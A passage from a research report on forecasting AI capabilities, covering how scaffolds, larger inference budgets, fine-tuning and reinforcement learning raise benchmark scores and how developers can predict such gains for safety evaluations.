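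Even so, a forecaster can't assume that scaffold gains on hard tasks will vanish as models improve. No single scaffold suited every model, either. Gemini with the plan-first scaffold had the highest Level 2 score of any combination (86%), but Haiku scored only 23% on Level 1 with that scaffold, well below its results with the other two scaffolds.

### Scaffolds written by models

Strong models can now write scaffolds for other models, which makes it easy to try many designs. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, gave a builder model 195 sample questions with answers and asked it to write a program around a weaker target model. The builder tested the program on the samples, analyzed the errors and revised it, without retraining the target. The questions came from four tests of reasoning about other minds, such as predicting where a character will look for an object that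 somebody moved while she was away. The study had 72 runs.

GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% alone and 76% with a scaffold, and the best run with a scaffold reached 91%. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored only 62% without one. Builders wrote better scaffolds when they reasoned for longer. Opus 4.7's scaffolds averaged 71% at its lowest reasoning setting and 86% at its highest.

Much of this improvement came from scaffolds that answered questions with ordinary code instead of relying on the target model. Many of them recognized the type of question and had code to answer it, and the more questions they handled this way, the higher they tended to score. One scaffold built by Opus 4.7 answered practically every question with code and fixed rules, and scored 88%. Such a result mostly measures the builder's skill at finding patterns in a benchmark, and is weak evidence about open research problems whose patterns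 nobody has found. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffolds, it gained 17 to 22 points, less than its average gain from other builders' scaffolds on the same platforms. That may be the fairer comparison for a new frontier model, which has no stronger model to build scaffolds for it until its successors arrive.

Qian and colleagues had the same five builders write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and for the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash to see how the gain depends on the target model. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison on other tasks, using a scaffold developed for a weak Qwen model and then given unchanged to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two rows of the table come from Qian and colleagues, and the last two come from *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*.

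| Model | Without the new scaffold | With it | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 75.0% | 26.2 points | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.1% | 87.1% | 11.0 points | 46% |
| Qwen | 29.2% | 78.0% | 48.8 points | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 93.6% | 9.2 points | 59% |

The gain in points falls steeply as the model gets stronger, but the share of errors removed falls much less. Part of the decline in points therefore occurs because a stronger model leaves fewer errors to correct. The average also hides cases where scaffolds lowered the score. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, this happened in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, mostly where the model was already doing well, but it never happened with GPT-5.4-mini. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also found that richer scaffolds added less to stronger models on SWE-bench Verified, though on a harder version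 of the benchmark the decline was smooth in only one of two model families.

Automatically written scaffolds often fail to improve scores on tasks other than those used to develop them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), such scaffolds raised scores on new tasks by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference with GPT-5.4, and lowered scores by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4-mini. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that one existing method of rewriting scaffolds lowered a model's score on new programming tasks from 73.2% to 69.0%. The rewritten scaffold gained 12.7 points by solving tasks that the original had failed, but lost 16.8 by failing tasks that the original had solved.

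Other results are more encouraging and show that a scaffold can carry over to another model, though the size of the gain isn't predictable. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8% on a test made up mostly of new tasks. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by between 4 and 23 points.

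### What training can absorb

A model absorbs a scaffold when it learns to do on its own what the scaffold made it do. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested when this is possible. They recorded a model's runs inside a scaffold, then trained a student model to reproduce the whole process in a single attempt without the scaffold.

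The first experiments used tiny models on bracket matching and a puzzle about pushing a box through a maze. The scaffolds searched through possible moves and could abandon bad ones. A student model of the same size as the original never caught up with the scaffolded model, even with more data or longer training. Larger students caught up and eventually overtook it. But a same-size student could match a simpler scaffold that deleted the last few symbols after an error and tried again, at least on problems like those the student had trained on. On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model needed no scaffold once it had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps.

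The researchers then tested competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that solved about 31% of the test problems alone. Their scaffold had the model draft many solutions and merge them in stages, which raised the score to 43.6% using 85 model calls. The 1.7-billion-parameter student levelled off near 36%, so it gained roughly two-fifths of the scaffold's improvement through training. A 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap.

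Gai and colleagues also prove that certain models cannot absorb some scaffolds. One example is the problem of deciding whether any route leads from s to t on a map of N places connected by one-way roads. Inside the scaffold, the model only has to say whether a road runs directly from one place to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the places reached so far, uses the model to check for roads out of each, and adds any new places until it finds t or runs out. This takes at most N² checks.

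Without the scaffold, the model has to answer from the whole map at once. Language models pass their input through a fixed number of layers, which under standard assumptions limits a single pass to a class of problems called TC⁰, those that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Suppose the model may also write some reasoning before it answers, up to a length of

$$T(n) = \lceil c\,\log_2(n+1) \rceil$$

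tokens for an input of length n, where c is a constant. If the vocabulary has k tokens, there are about n^(c log₂ k) possible pieces of reasoning. That number grows only as a power of n, so a circuit could check all of them side by side while adding just two layers. Reasoning this short therefore doesn't take the model beyond TC⁰. But route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which most complexity theorists believe is not contained in TC⁰. If they are right, no amount of training will enable such a model to answer correctly for every map.

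The proof has little bearing on today's reasoning models. For an input of a million symbols and c = 1, it allows only 20 tokens of reasoning, whereas these models write thousands. It also concerns every possible map, and a model could fail on some but still handle nearly all that arise in practice.

A smaller experiment in the same paper may be closer to the situation of a frontier model. It used QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained intensively to write mathematical proofs. The solution-merging scaffold gave no clear gain with up to seven calls. Only a much larger scaffold did, and its full record would have been over five times the length limit for the planned student training. Intensive training may already have given the model the benefit of a small scaffold but not of a large one, though the researchers did not test this by training a student.

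### Extrapolating a scaffold gain

Training seems most likely to replace the parts of a scaffold that amount to good working habits, such as making a plan, running the tests, checking the answer and trying again after an error. A model can learn to do these things in its own reasoning, and the latest models apparently have on programming tasks. Some scaffolding then becomes a hindrance. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting strategies became less useful, or even harmful, with stronger models.

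Training can't as easily replace the access to the outside world that a scaffold provides. However well trained, a model still needs some external means to run a program, browse the web, query a private database or operate laboratory equipment, and even mini-SWE-agent provides a shell. A scaffold can also continue a search beyond what the model can keep track of in one attempt, so it may still help on very long tasks, though larger models and longer reasoning would reduce that advantage.

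The gain an older model got from better scaffolding can badly overpredict the gain for a newer one. On SWE-bench Verified, better scaffolding raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33% to 62.2%. Adding those 29 points to Opus 4.5's score of 76.8% in the minimal scaffold would give an impossible 106%. An S-curve avoids that by multiplying the odds of success instead. Sonnet's odds rose by a factor of about 3.3, and the same factor would take Opus 4.5 to 92%. In OpenHands, Opus 4.5 scored 77.6%. Some other scaffold might have done better, but the forecast still looks much too high, most likely because Opus 4.5 had already learned much of what the older scaffolds supplied.

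A developer can reduce this error by testing its most recent models in both a minimal and a rich scaffold, with the same tools and token budget, and forecasting the minimal-scaffold score and the gap between the two scores separately. Scores from different scaffolds should not go into one trend line. Epoch AI, for example, leaves older results out of the default graph on its *SWE-bench Verified* page because it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

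Opus 4.7 gained 14 to 28 points on GAIA from a change of tools and scaffold, which suggests that a strong model can still improve a great deal this way. A small average gap on programming tests is therefore weak evidence that a planned model will stay below the upper edge of the useful-but-manageable band.

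## How far does more inference compute raise performance?

A finished model often does better when it can spend more tokens on a task, even with the same scaffold. Raising the token budget well above its usual level adds about 12 percentage points on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others. The gains are large and still growing on hacking tasks, which matter most for the upper edge of the useful-but-manageable band.

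### Longer attempts and repeated attempts

A model with ten million tokens to find a software bug can use them all in one long search or split them into ten separate searches of a million tokens each. A long search gives it time to test its work and recover from mistakes, while starting a new search lets it escape from a bad start.

The benefit of repeated attempts follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

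$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 100 attempts, the model will therefore solve the problem at least once about 87% of the time.

Benchmark tasks vary widely in difficulty, so *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives each task its own success probability, p, and averages the formula over all the tasks to get the expected score. Suppose p is 0.02 for half the tasks and 0 for the rest. After 100 attempts per task, the model will have solved about 43% of the benchmark, and no number of attempts can take it past 50%. A forecaster who put only the average success rate of 1% into the formula would predict 63%. Using the average always makes the forecast too high when tasks differ, because each further attempt adds less than the one before.

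Tests can't easily distinguish a task with p = 0 from one with a very small p. If a model fails a task five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Even 100 straight failures only lower that limit to about 3%. A task with p = 0.0001 would look impossible in almost any test, but 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of solving it at least once. A thief with stolen weights and plenty of computing power could make that many attempts, so a task that looks impossible in a developer's tests may still be solvable for the people who set the upper edge.

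### Recognising the right answer

The formula counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but someone still has to identify the successful attempt. This is easy on some tasks. An attacker can see whether an exploit worked, a programmer can run the tests, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof.

Without such a check, most of the benefit can disappear. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the right answer turns up twice in 100 attempts and some wrong answer turns up ten times. An imperfect checker helps only partly. If it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, then in 100 attempts with p = 0.02 it will accept about two right answers and five wrong ones. An accepted answer picked at random will then be right less than a third of the time.

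Repeated attempts therefore probably increase a model's risk more than its usefulness for alignment research. Some of that research has measurable results, such as whether a new training method reduces a particular kind of bad behaviour. But nobody has an automatic test for whether a proposed safety argument would hold for a much more capable model, and reading 100 such arguments might take an expert at least as long as writing one.

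### What larger budgets added

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done much of the recent work on this question. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments that let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

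AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The token limit doubles 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. This would still be affordable, because an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. The expense for an evaluator comes from running many tasks many times.

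*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper, extends the work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models, though no benchmark covers all 12. Its main experiment used six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. All the models ran in the same ReAct loop. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. The scaffold reported whether each answer was correct in half of the runs and only acknowledged the answer in the other half.

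The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of each benchmark's usual range to the level used in the experiment. The last column divides that gain by the size of the budget increase on a logarithmic scale.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Budget increase (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Expert academic questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
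| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the budget rose by little more than a third. Its scores were still rising at 10 million tokens for all six models, as were scores on AISI's short hacking tasks for all ten models tested there. HealthBench scores had clearly stopped improving with longer attempts. The averages also hide wide differences between models. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so each is worth about 8 points.

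AISI's public summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, gives larger numbers. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by "~25%" on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and by "~22%" on HLE, where the budget stopped at 5 million. It doesn't state whether these are relative increases or percentage points. The HLE figure must be relative, since the average gain in the paper was only 11.9 points over a much wider range of budgets. The models averaged 41.7% on HLE at 5 million tokens, so a relative gain of 22% would mean a rise of 7.5 points, from about 34%. The software figure is probably relative too, which would mean a rise of about 13 points on TerminalBench, to 66%. This is less certain because the paper's tables don't list scores at 1 million tokens.

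### How the models used the extra tokens

Some of these gains came from making more guesses. On HLE, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose 17 points between the first submission and the last. The gain was 25 points when the scaffold told the models which answers were wrong, and 9 points when it did not. Even the 9 points overstate the benefit to a real user, because the scoring gave credit for any correct submission, and a user without an answer key would not know which one to trust. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

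A language model graded the HLE answers, so with enough attempts a wrong answer might eventually be marked correct. The researchers checked the grades against two stronger models and found that the grader had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that error rate, the repeated-attempt formula gives a false gain of at most 0.5 points after ten attempts and 4.9 points after 100, so grading errors explain very little of the result.

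The paper also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the HLE score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it added only about 3 points, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Those tasks take many tokens, so splitting a smaller budget leaves each attempt too short to make progress. Splitting the budget lowered the FrontierMath scores of the three newest models tested on it.

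Models generally need more tokens to solve tasks that take people longer. AISI compared the time that skilled humans need for 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. The token count grew as human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person an hour should need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens as one that takes a minute. AISI's own rule of thumb rises much more steeply, from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures can only be rough orders of magnitude, and a forecaster should fit the relationship to the tasks at hand.

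A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have made every model look incapable of the attack.

### Where the gains run out

Other studies found little benefit from extra tokens past a certain point. On *BeyondSWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks that go beyond fixing a bug in one project, performance rose with token use at first, then levelled off or fell. In many of the most expensive runs, the model kept repeating searches and failed repairs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise argues that performance plateaus after some number of tokens.

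Both studies compare runs that happened to use different amounts of compute. A stuck model tends to keep generating tokens, and harder tasks take more tokens, so long runs can have poor results even if a higher limit would never hurt. AISI's curves have the opposite bias. A task counts as solved once the model submits a correct answer, so the curves can't fall, whatever the model does afterwards.

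*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends a cleaner comparison, which is to calculate what a completed run would have scored if it had stopped earlier. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with inference compute. But on a test of defensive security work, the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, used about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models. This may be because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, while an investigator searching logs gets no such signal.

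Even on tasks where more inference compute helps, the gains slow as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but at the largest budgets they improved more slowly than independent repeated sampling would. At that point, a user who can reliably pick the best result would do better to start a new attempt than to continue the same one.

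Finding that point for a new model takes a lot of compute. A developer can draw a curve from a few runs, but its shape may be due to random variation. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculated how many answers an evaluator would need to establish a curve for repeated sampling at 64 different budgets, to within about 3 points at 95% confidence. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the standard method needs 192,000 answers, or 1,920 per question. Much of that sampling is avoidable if the evaluator cares only about those 100 questions and not about others like them. AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but still lists this as an open question.

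### Newer models gain more from large budgets

According to AISI, a larger inference budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests until late 2025, because models lost track of what they had done and could not recover from failures. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

The AISI paper measured how quickly each model's score rose as it used more tokens, once it had begun to solve tasks. On the hacking tasks, newer models almost always gained faster than older ones. The pattern was weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where the newer model gained faster in about 12 of the 15 possible pairs, and there was little or no such trend on HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Newer models also solved harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, solved them more consistently, but they did not always need fewer tokens. They did worse than their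 predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

A curve of score against tokens measured on the last model can therefore understate how much the next model will gain from more tokens. Suppose the last model scored 30% at 1 million tokens and gained 5 points from each tenfold increase, and a developer expects the planned model to score 45% at 1 million. If the developer assumes the same gain per tenfold increase, the forecast for 100 million tokens is 55%. If the new model gains 10 points per tenfold increase, it will score 65%. The forecast could be exactly right for the ordinary test at 1 million tokens and still be 10 points too low at 100 million, the budget that matters for safety. AISI also found that the measured trend in the length of hacking tasks models can complete is steeper with larger token budgets.

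A better method is to test several generations of models with the same scaffold and range of budgets, then extrapolate the slope as well as the starting score. The six to ten models in AISI's data are few for this purpose, but a developer could add its own older models. If the slope has been rising from one generation to the next, the last model's curve is a sensible lower estimate.

The forecaster also has to decide how large a budget to assume. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so a small company may later be able to afford what only a government could afford at release. Part of that fall comes from newer, more efficient models, which don't make an old model any cheaper to run. But computation itself also gets cheaper, and the budget for the upper edge should allow for that over the whole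 period in which somebody might misuse the model.

### Predicting the gain from a model's answers

In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, first released in June 2026, Zhang and Li (2027) try to predict, without running the full experiment, how much a model will gain from repeated attempts. They study best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers, a second model called a reward model rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. The gain is the accuracy of the chosen answer minus the model's average accuracy on a single attempt.

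Zhang and Li had each model write 64 answers to each of 200 questions. From these they computed four statistics, which measure how widely the answers to a question are spread, how much the model's consistency varies from question to question, how much its answers vary in length, and how early the first correct answer appears. The idea is that the reward model has nothing to choose from if a model gives the same answer 64 times, whereas varied answers may include a correct one.

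A linear formula then turns these statistics into a predicted gain. The researchers tested it on 56 combinations of a post-trained model (2 to 9 billion parameters) and a subject, either mathematics or programming. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual ranking. Most of the formula's accuracy may come from the spread of answers, since a single statistic measuring that spread reached a correlation of 0.89 on nearly the same set.

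The method did not work everywhere. Predictions from an earlier version with 18 statistics had no correlation with the gains from choosing the most common answer. When Zhang and Li left out all the programming results and tried to predict them from mathematics, the correlation was −0.56, so the predicted ranking was closer to reversed than to correct. This suggests the method may work poorly on a new kind of task, such as alignment research.

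The larger problem for a forecast before training is that the method needs answers from the trained model and some questions with known solutions. The only step it saves is running the reward model. A developer could apply it to small models and extrapolate the four statistics to the planned model, but this would add another uncertain step, and post-training can change how varied a model's answers are.

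### Is the elicitation gap growing or shrinking?

If each new model leaves less capability for others to draw out later, first test scores will become a better guide to a model's risks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks this remaining capability, called the elicitation gap, has stayed about the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning. This should bring out most of what a model can easily do, at least on tasks like those in its training and with the same inference budget. But he thinks models may still be performing below their potential on messy real-world tasks whose results are hard to check.

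The AISI paper concludes, on the contrary, that tests with a fixed budget can increasingly understate what new models can do. The two claims are compatible because they concern different parts of the gap. Let S(B₀) be a model's score in an ordinary test with budget B₀, and E(B) its elicitable capability with budget B. For a larger budget B₁,

$$E(B_1) - S(B_0) = \big[E(B_0) - S(B_0)\big] + \big[E(B_1) - E(B_0)\big]$$

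Greenblatt's claim is about the first bracket, what better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning could add without using more tokens. AISI's claim is about the second bracket, the effect of a larger token budget. In the invented figures below, the first bracket shrinks while the second grows.

| | Ordinary test, 1 million tokens | Best elicitation, 1 million tokens | Best elicitation, 50 million tokens | Gap at the same budget | Gain from the larger budget |
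|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 45% | 50% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Newer model | 55% | 60% | 80% | 5 points | 20 points |

The total gap in this example grows from 20 points to 25. Reinforcement learning may well be causing both changes, since the working habits that make a model less dependent on a scaffold can also help it keep making progress through a much longer attempt.

Some disagreement remains about the value of extra compute. Greenblatt considered inference budgets comparable to human wages or higher, and guessed that they might give a model the capabilities otherwise expected 6 to 12 months later, at a much higher cost. He was writing when GPT-5 was current, and AISI dates the change in hacking tasks to the models that came just after it. AISI's budgets were also far smaller than those he considered, since $10 buys only a few minutes of a security expert's time.

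Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why inference costs are rising. Models are taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, and they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Much of what AISI measured could be due to larger tasks. A model that needs 30 million tokens for 20 hours of expert work is still cheap, but a test that stops it at 10 million ends before it can finish.

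AISI's results also cover only part of elicitation. Aaron Scher points out that people often equate elicitation with scaling inference compute, which he considers a small part of it. He also notes that developers replace their main models every few months, so few people have a reason to keep improving an old one. The gap in public results at a fixed budget may therefore be small partly because few people spent long looking for a larger one.

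## Can gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning be predicted?

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model itself, unlike scaffolds and larger token budgets, and they can improve it a great deal without much further pre-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the average test score of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that shared most of their pre-training.

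So far, forecasters can predict gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only a short way ahead. Fine-tuning small models can reveal which abilities will appear with two to four times as much compute, and results from the first half of a reinforcement-learning run predict those from the second half quite well. A base model's success rate over many attempts is a useful guide to how well it will perform after reinforcement learning, but not a reliable upper limit.

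### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

Some abilities stay at chance level in every small model, so forecasters have no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on the task makes such an ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They measured how capable a model must be before the ability appears as the number of fine-tuning examples shrinks, then extrapolated to models with no fine-tuning that are given only a few worked examples in the prompt.

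The procedure starts with saved checkpoints from a small model's pre-training run. The forecaster records each checkpoint's loss, fine-tunes it on random subsets of the task's training examples, and tests all the resulting models. Two formulas, fitted together, describe the results:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

L is the checkpoint's pre-training loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. While the loss is above E(D), the score stays at its floor, B. Once the loss falls below E(D), the score rises linearly with slope A. The constants k, α and c describe how the point of emergence moves with the amount of fine-tuning data.

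Suppose that α = 1 and that each tenfold cut in the fine-tuning data lowers E by 0.1. If models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples begin to succeed at a loss of 2.1, those fine-tuned on 500 will begin at 2.0 and those fine-tuned on 50 at 1.9. A model with only five examples in its prompt should then begin to succeed at about 1.8. The developer can use the ordinary curve from compute to loss to calculate how large a training run is needed to reach that loss.

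Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored near chance, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the loss at which they predicted emergence was within 0.1 of the loss at which it occurred. They then left out the more heavily trained checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed.

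| Task | What it tests | How far ahead the forecast worked (training compute) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

These distances are short compared with the thousandfold extrapolation that OpenAI managed for GPT-4, but OpenAI's small models could already solve some of the problems. The results were also somewhat noisy. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though another, based on weaker checkpoints, had succeeded.

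The method can be imprecise, as a harder test shows. The three LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve them would emerge at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model to check the prediction. By the same conversion from loss to model size, an error of 0.1 in the loss, which they counted as a success, could make the estimated size wrong by a factor of two or more. Many of the errors in loss that they could check were much smaller than 0.1.

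The risk of misuse should also be judged by the point at which the ability emerges with fine-tuning, because a thief who has stolen the weights can fine-tune them. That point is E(D), where D is the amount of data the thief has. In the invented case, a thief with 5,000 examples gets a working model at a loss of 2.1, while ordinary prompting shows no ability until the loss falls to 1.8. The same fit gives both points. OpenLLaMA models of different sizes but equal loss also performed about equally well after fine-tuning, which is some reason to trust the small model's results as a guide to the large one's.

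A developer can use the method before pre-training because it needs only training examples for the task and smaller models built in the same way as the planned one. It suits narrow skills best. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less where a model has to combine many skills, as agents do. Hacking and alignment research are both tasks of that kind.

### The curve of a reinforcement-learning run

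In the most common kind of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program marks each as right (1) or wrong (0). Training makes an answer more likely if its mark is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If one of 16 answers is right, the average is 0.0625, so the right answer is about 0.94 above it and each wrong answer is about 0.06 below. If all 16 are wrong, every mark equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

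Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how scores rise during such training. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour. They fitted each run with a sigmoid:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting score. The S-curve has a ceiling (A), a midpoint (C_mid), where the model has made half its total gain, and a steepness (B), which the researchers treat as a measure of efficiency.

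The table applies the formula to two versions of the researchers' recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model. One limits the model to about 14,000 tokens per answer and the other to about 32,000. The values of A, B and C_mid are published, but the starting score of 30% is assumed for this example. For the 14,000-token version at 10,000 GPU-hours, (C_mid/C)^B is (2,542/10,000)^1.92 = 0.072. The model has therefore achieved 1/1.072, or 93%, of its possible 31-point gain, and it scores about 59%.

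| GPU-hours | Short answers (A = 61.0%, B = 1.92, C_mid = 2,542) | Long answers (A = 64.5%, B = 1.89, C_mid = 11,272) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.4% | 36.1% |
| 10,000 | 58.9% | 45.3% |
| 20,000 | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 64.0% |

At 10,000 GPU-hours, the short version leads by almost 14 points, so a developer who compared the two then would choose it, although the long version eventually does better. Fitting a curve to each version's results and comparing the ceilings avoids that mistake. The ceilings from three runs of one recipe differed so little that Khatri and colleagues suggested an error margin of 2 points, so the 3.5-point difference between the two versions' ceilings is probably real.

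In the largest test, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the score levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted a ceiling of 100%. On Scout, a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 45,000.

This was an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by the end of the run. The forecast correctly predicted that the run would flatten, but only about 5% of the gain was left to predict. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, explain that the ceiling can't be estimated reliably until a run has started to level off. An early fit may predict the next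 stretch of training well and still be far off about the ceiling.

Each forecast also applies to only one training recipe. A more precise number format in the model's last layer raised one recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Another recipe, modelled on DeepSeek's, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its answers hit the length limit. A fitted ceiling therefore doesn't limit what someone with the weights and a better recipe could achieve later.

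The curve also doesn't cover other kinds of task, because Khatri and colleagues fitted it to results on 1,000 problems held out from the mathematics training dataset. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. So a smooth curve for mathematics is weak evidence about how the same training will affect a model's hacking skills.

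The method requires a finished base model and results from the early part of the run, which in these tests meant the first third to half. The forecast therefore comes too late to inform decisions about pre-training, but it can help a developer decide whether to continue an expensive run or pause it before the model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

### Does the base model set a limit?

A forecast made before any reinforcement learning would be more useful. One possible predictor is the base model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give, pass@k for a large k should be an upper limit on the share of problems the trained model can solve.

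Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is largely so. They compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The further-trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. The table shows one of their runs, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a test of competition mathematics.

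| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 given many attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school-mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

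Even if the limit holds, it gives a vague forecast. Before training, this model's developer would have known that its single-attempt score was 10.2% and that the limit was roughly 69.1%. Training raised the score to 28.3%. With all six training algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A limit this loose might sometimes show that a model will stay below the upper edge of the useful-but-manageable band, but it can't show that the model will reach the lower edge.

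The limit also doesn't apply to distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Anyone who holds stolen weights can fine-tune them this way once stronger models are available, so the base model's own successes don't limit what they could get out of it.

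### What longer training can find

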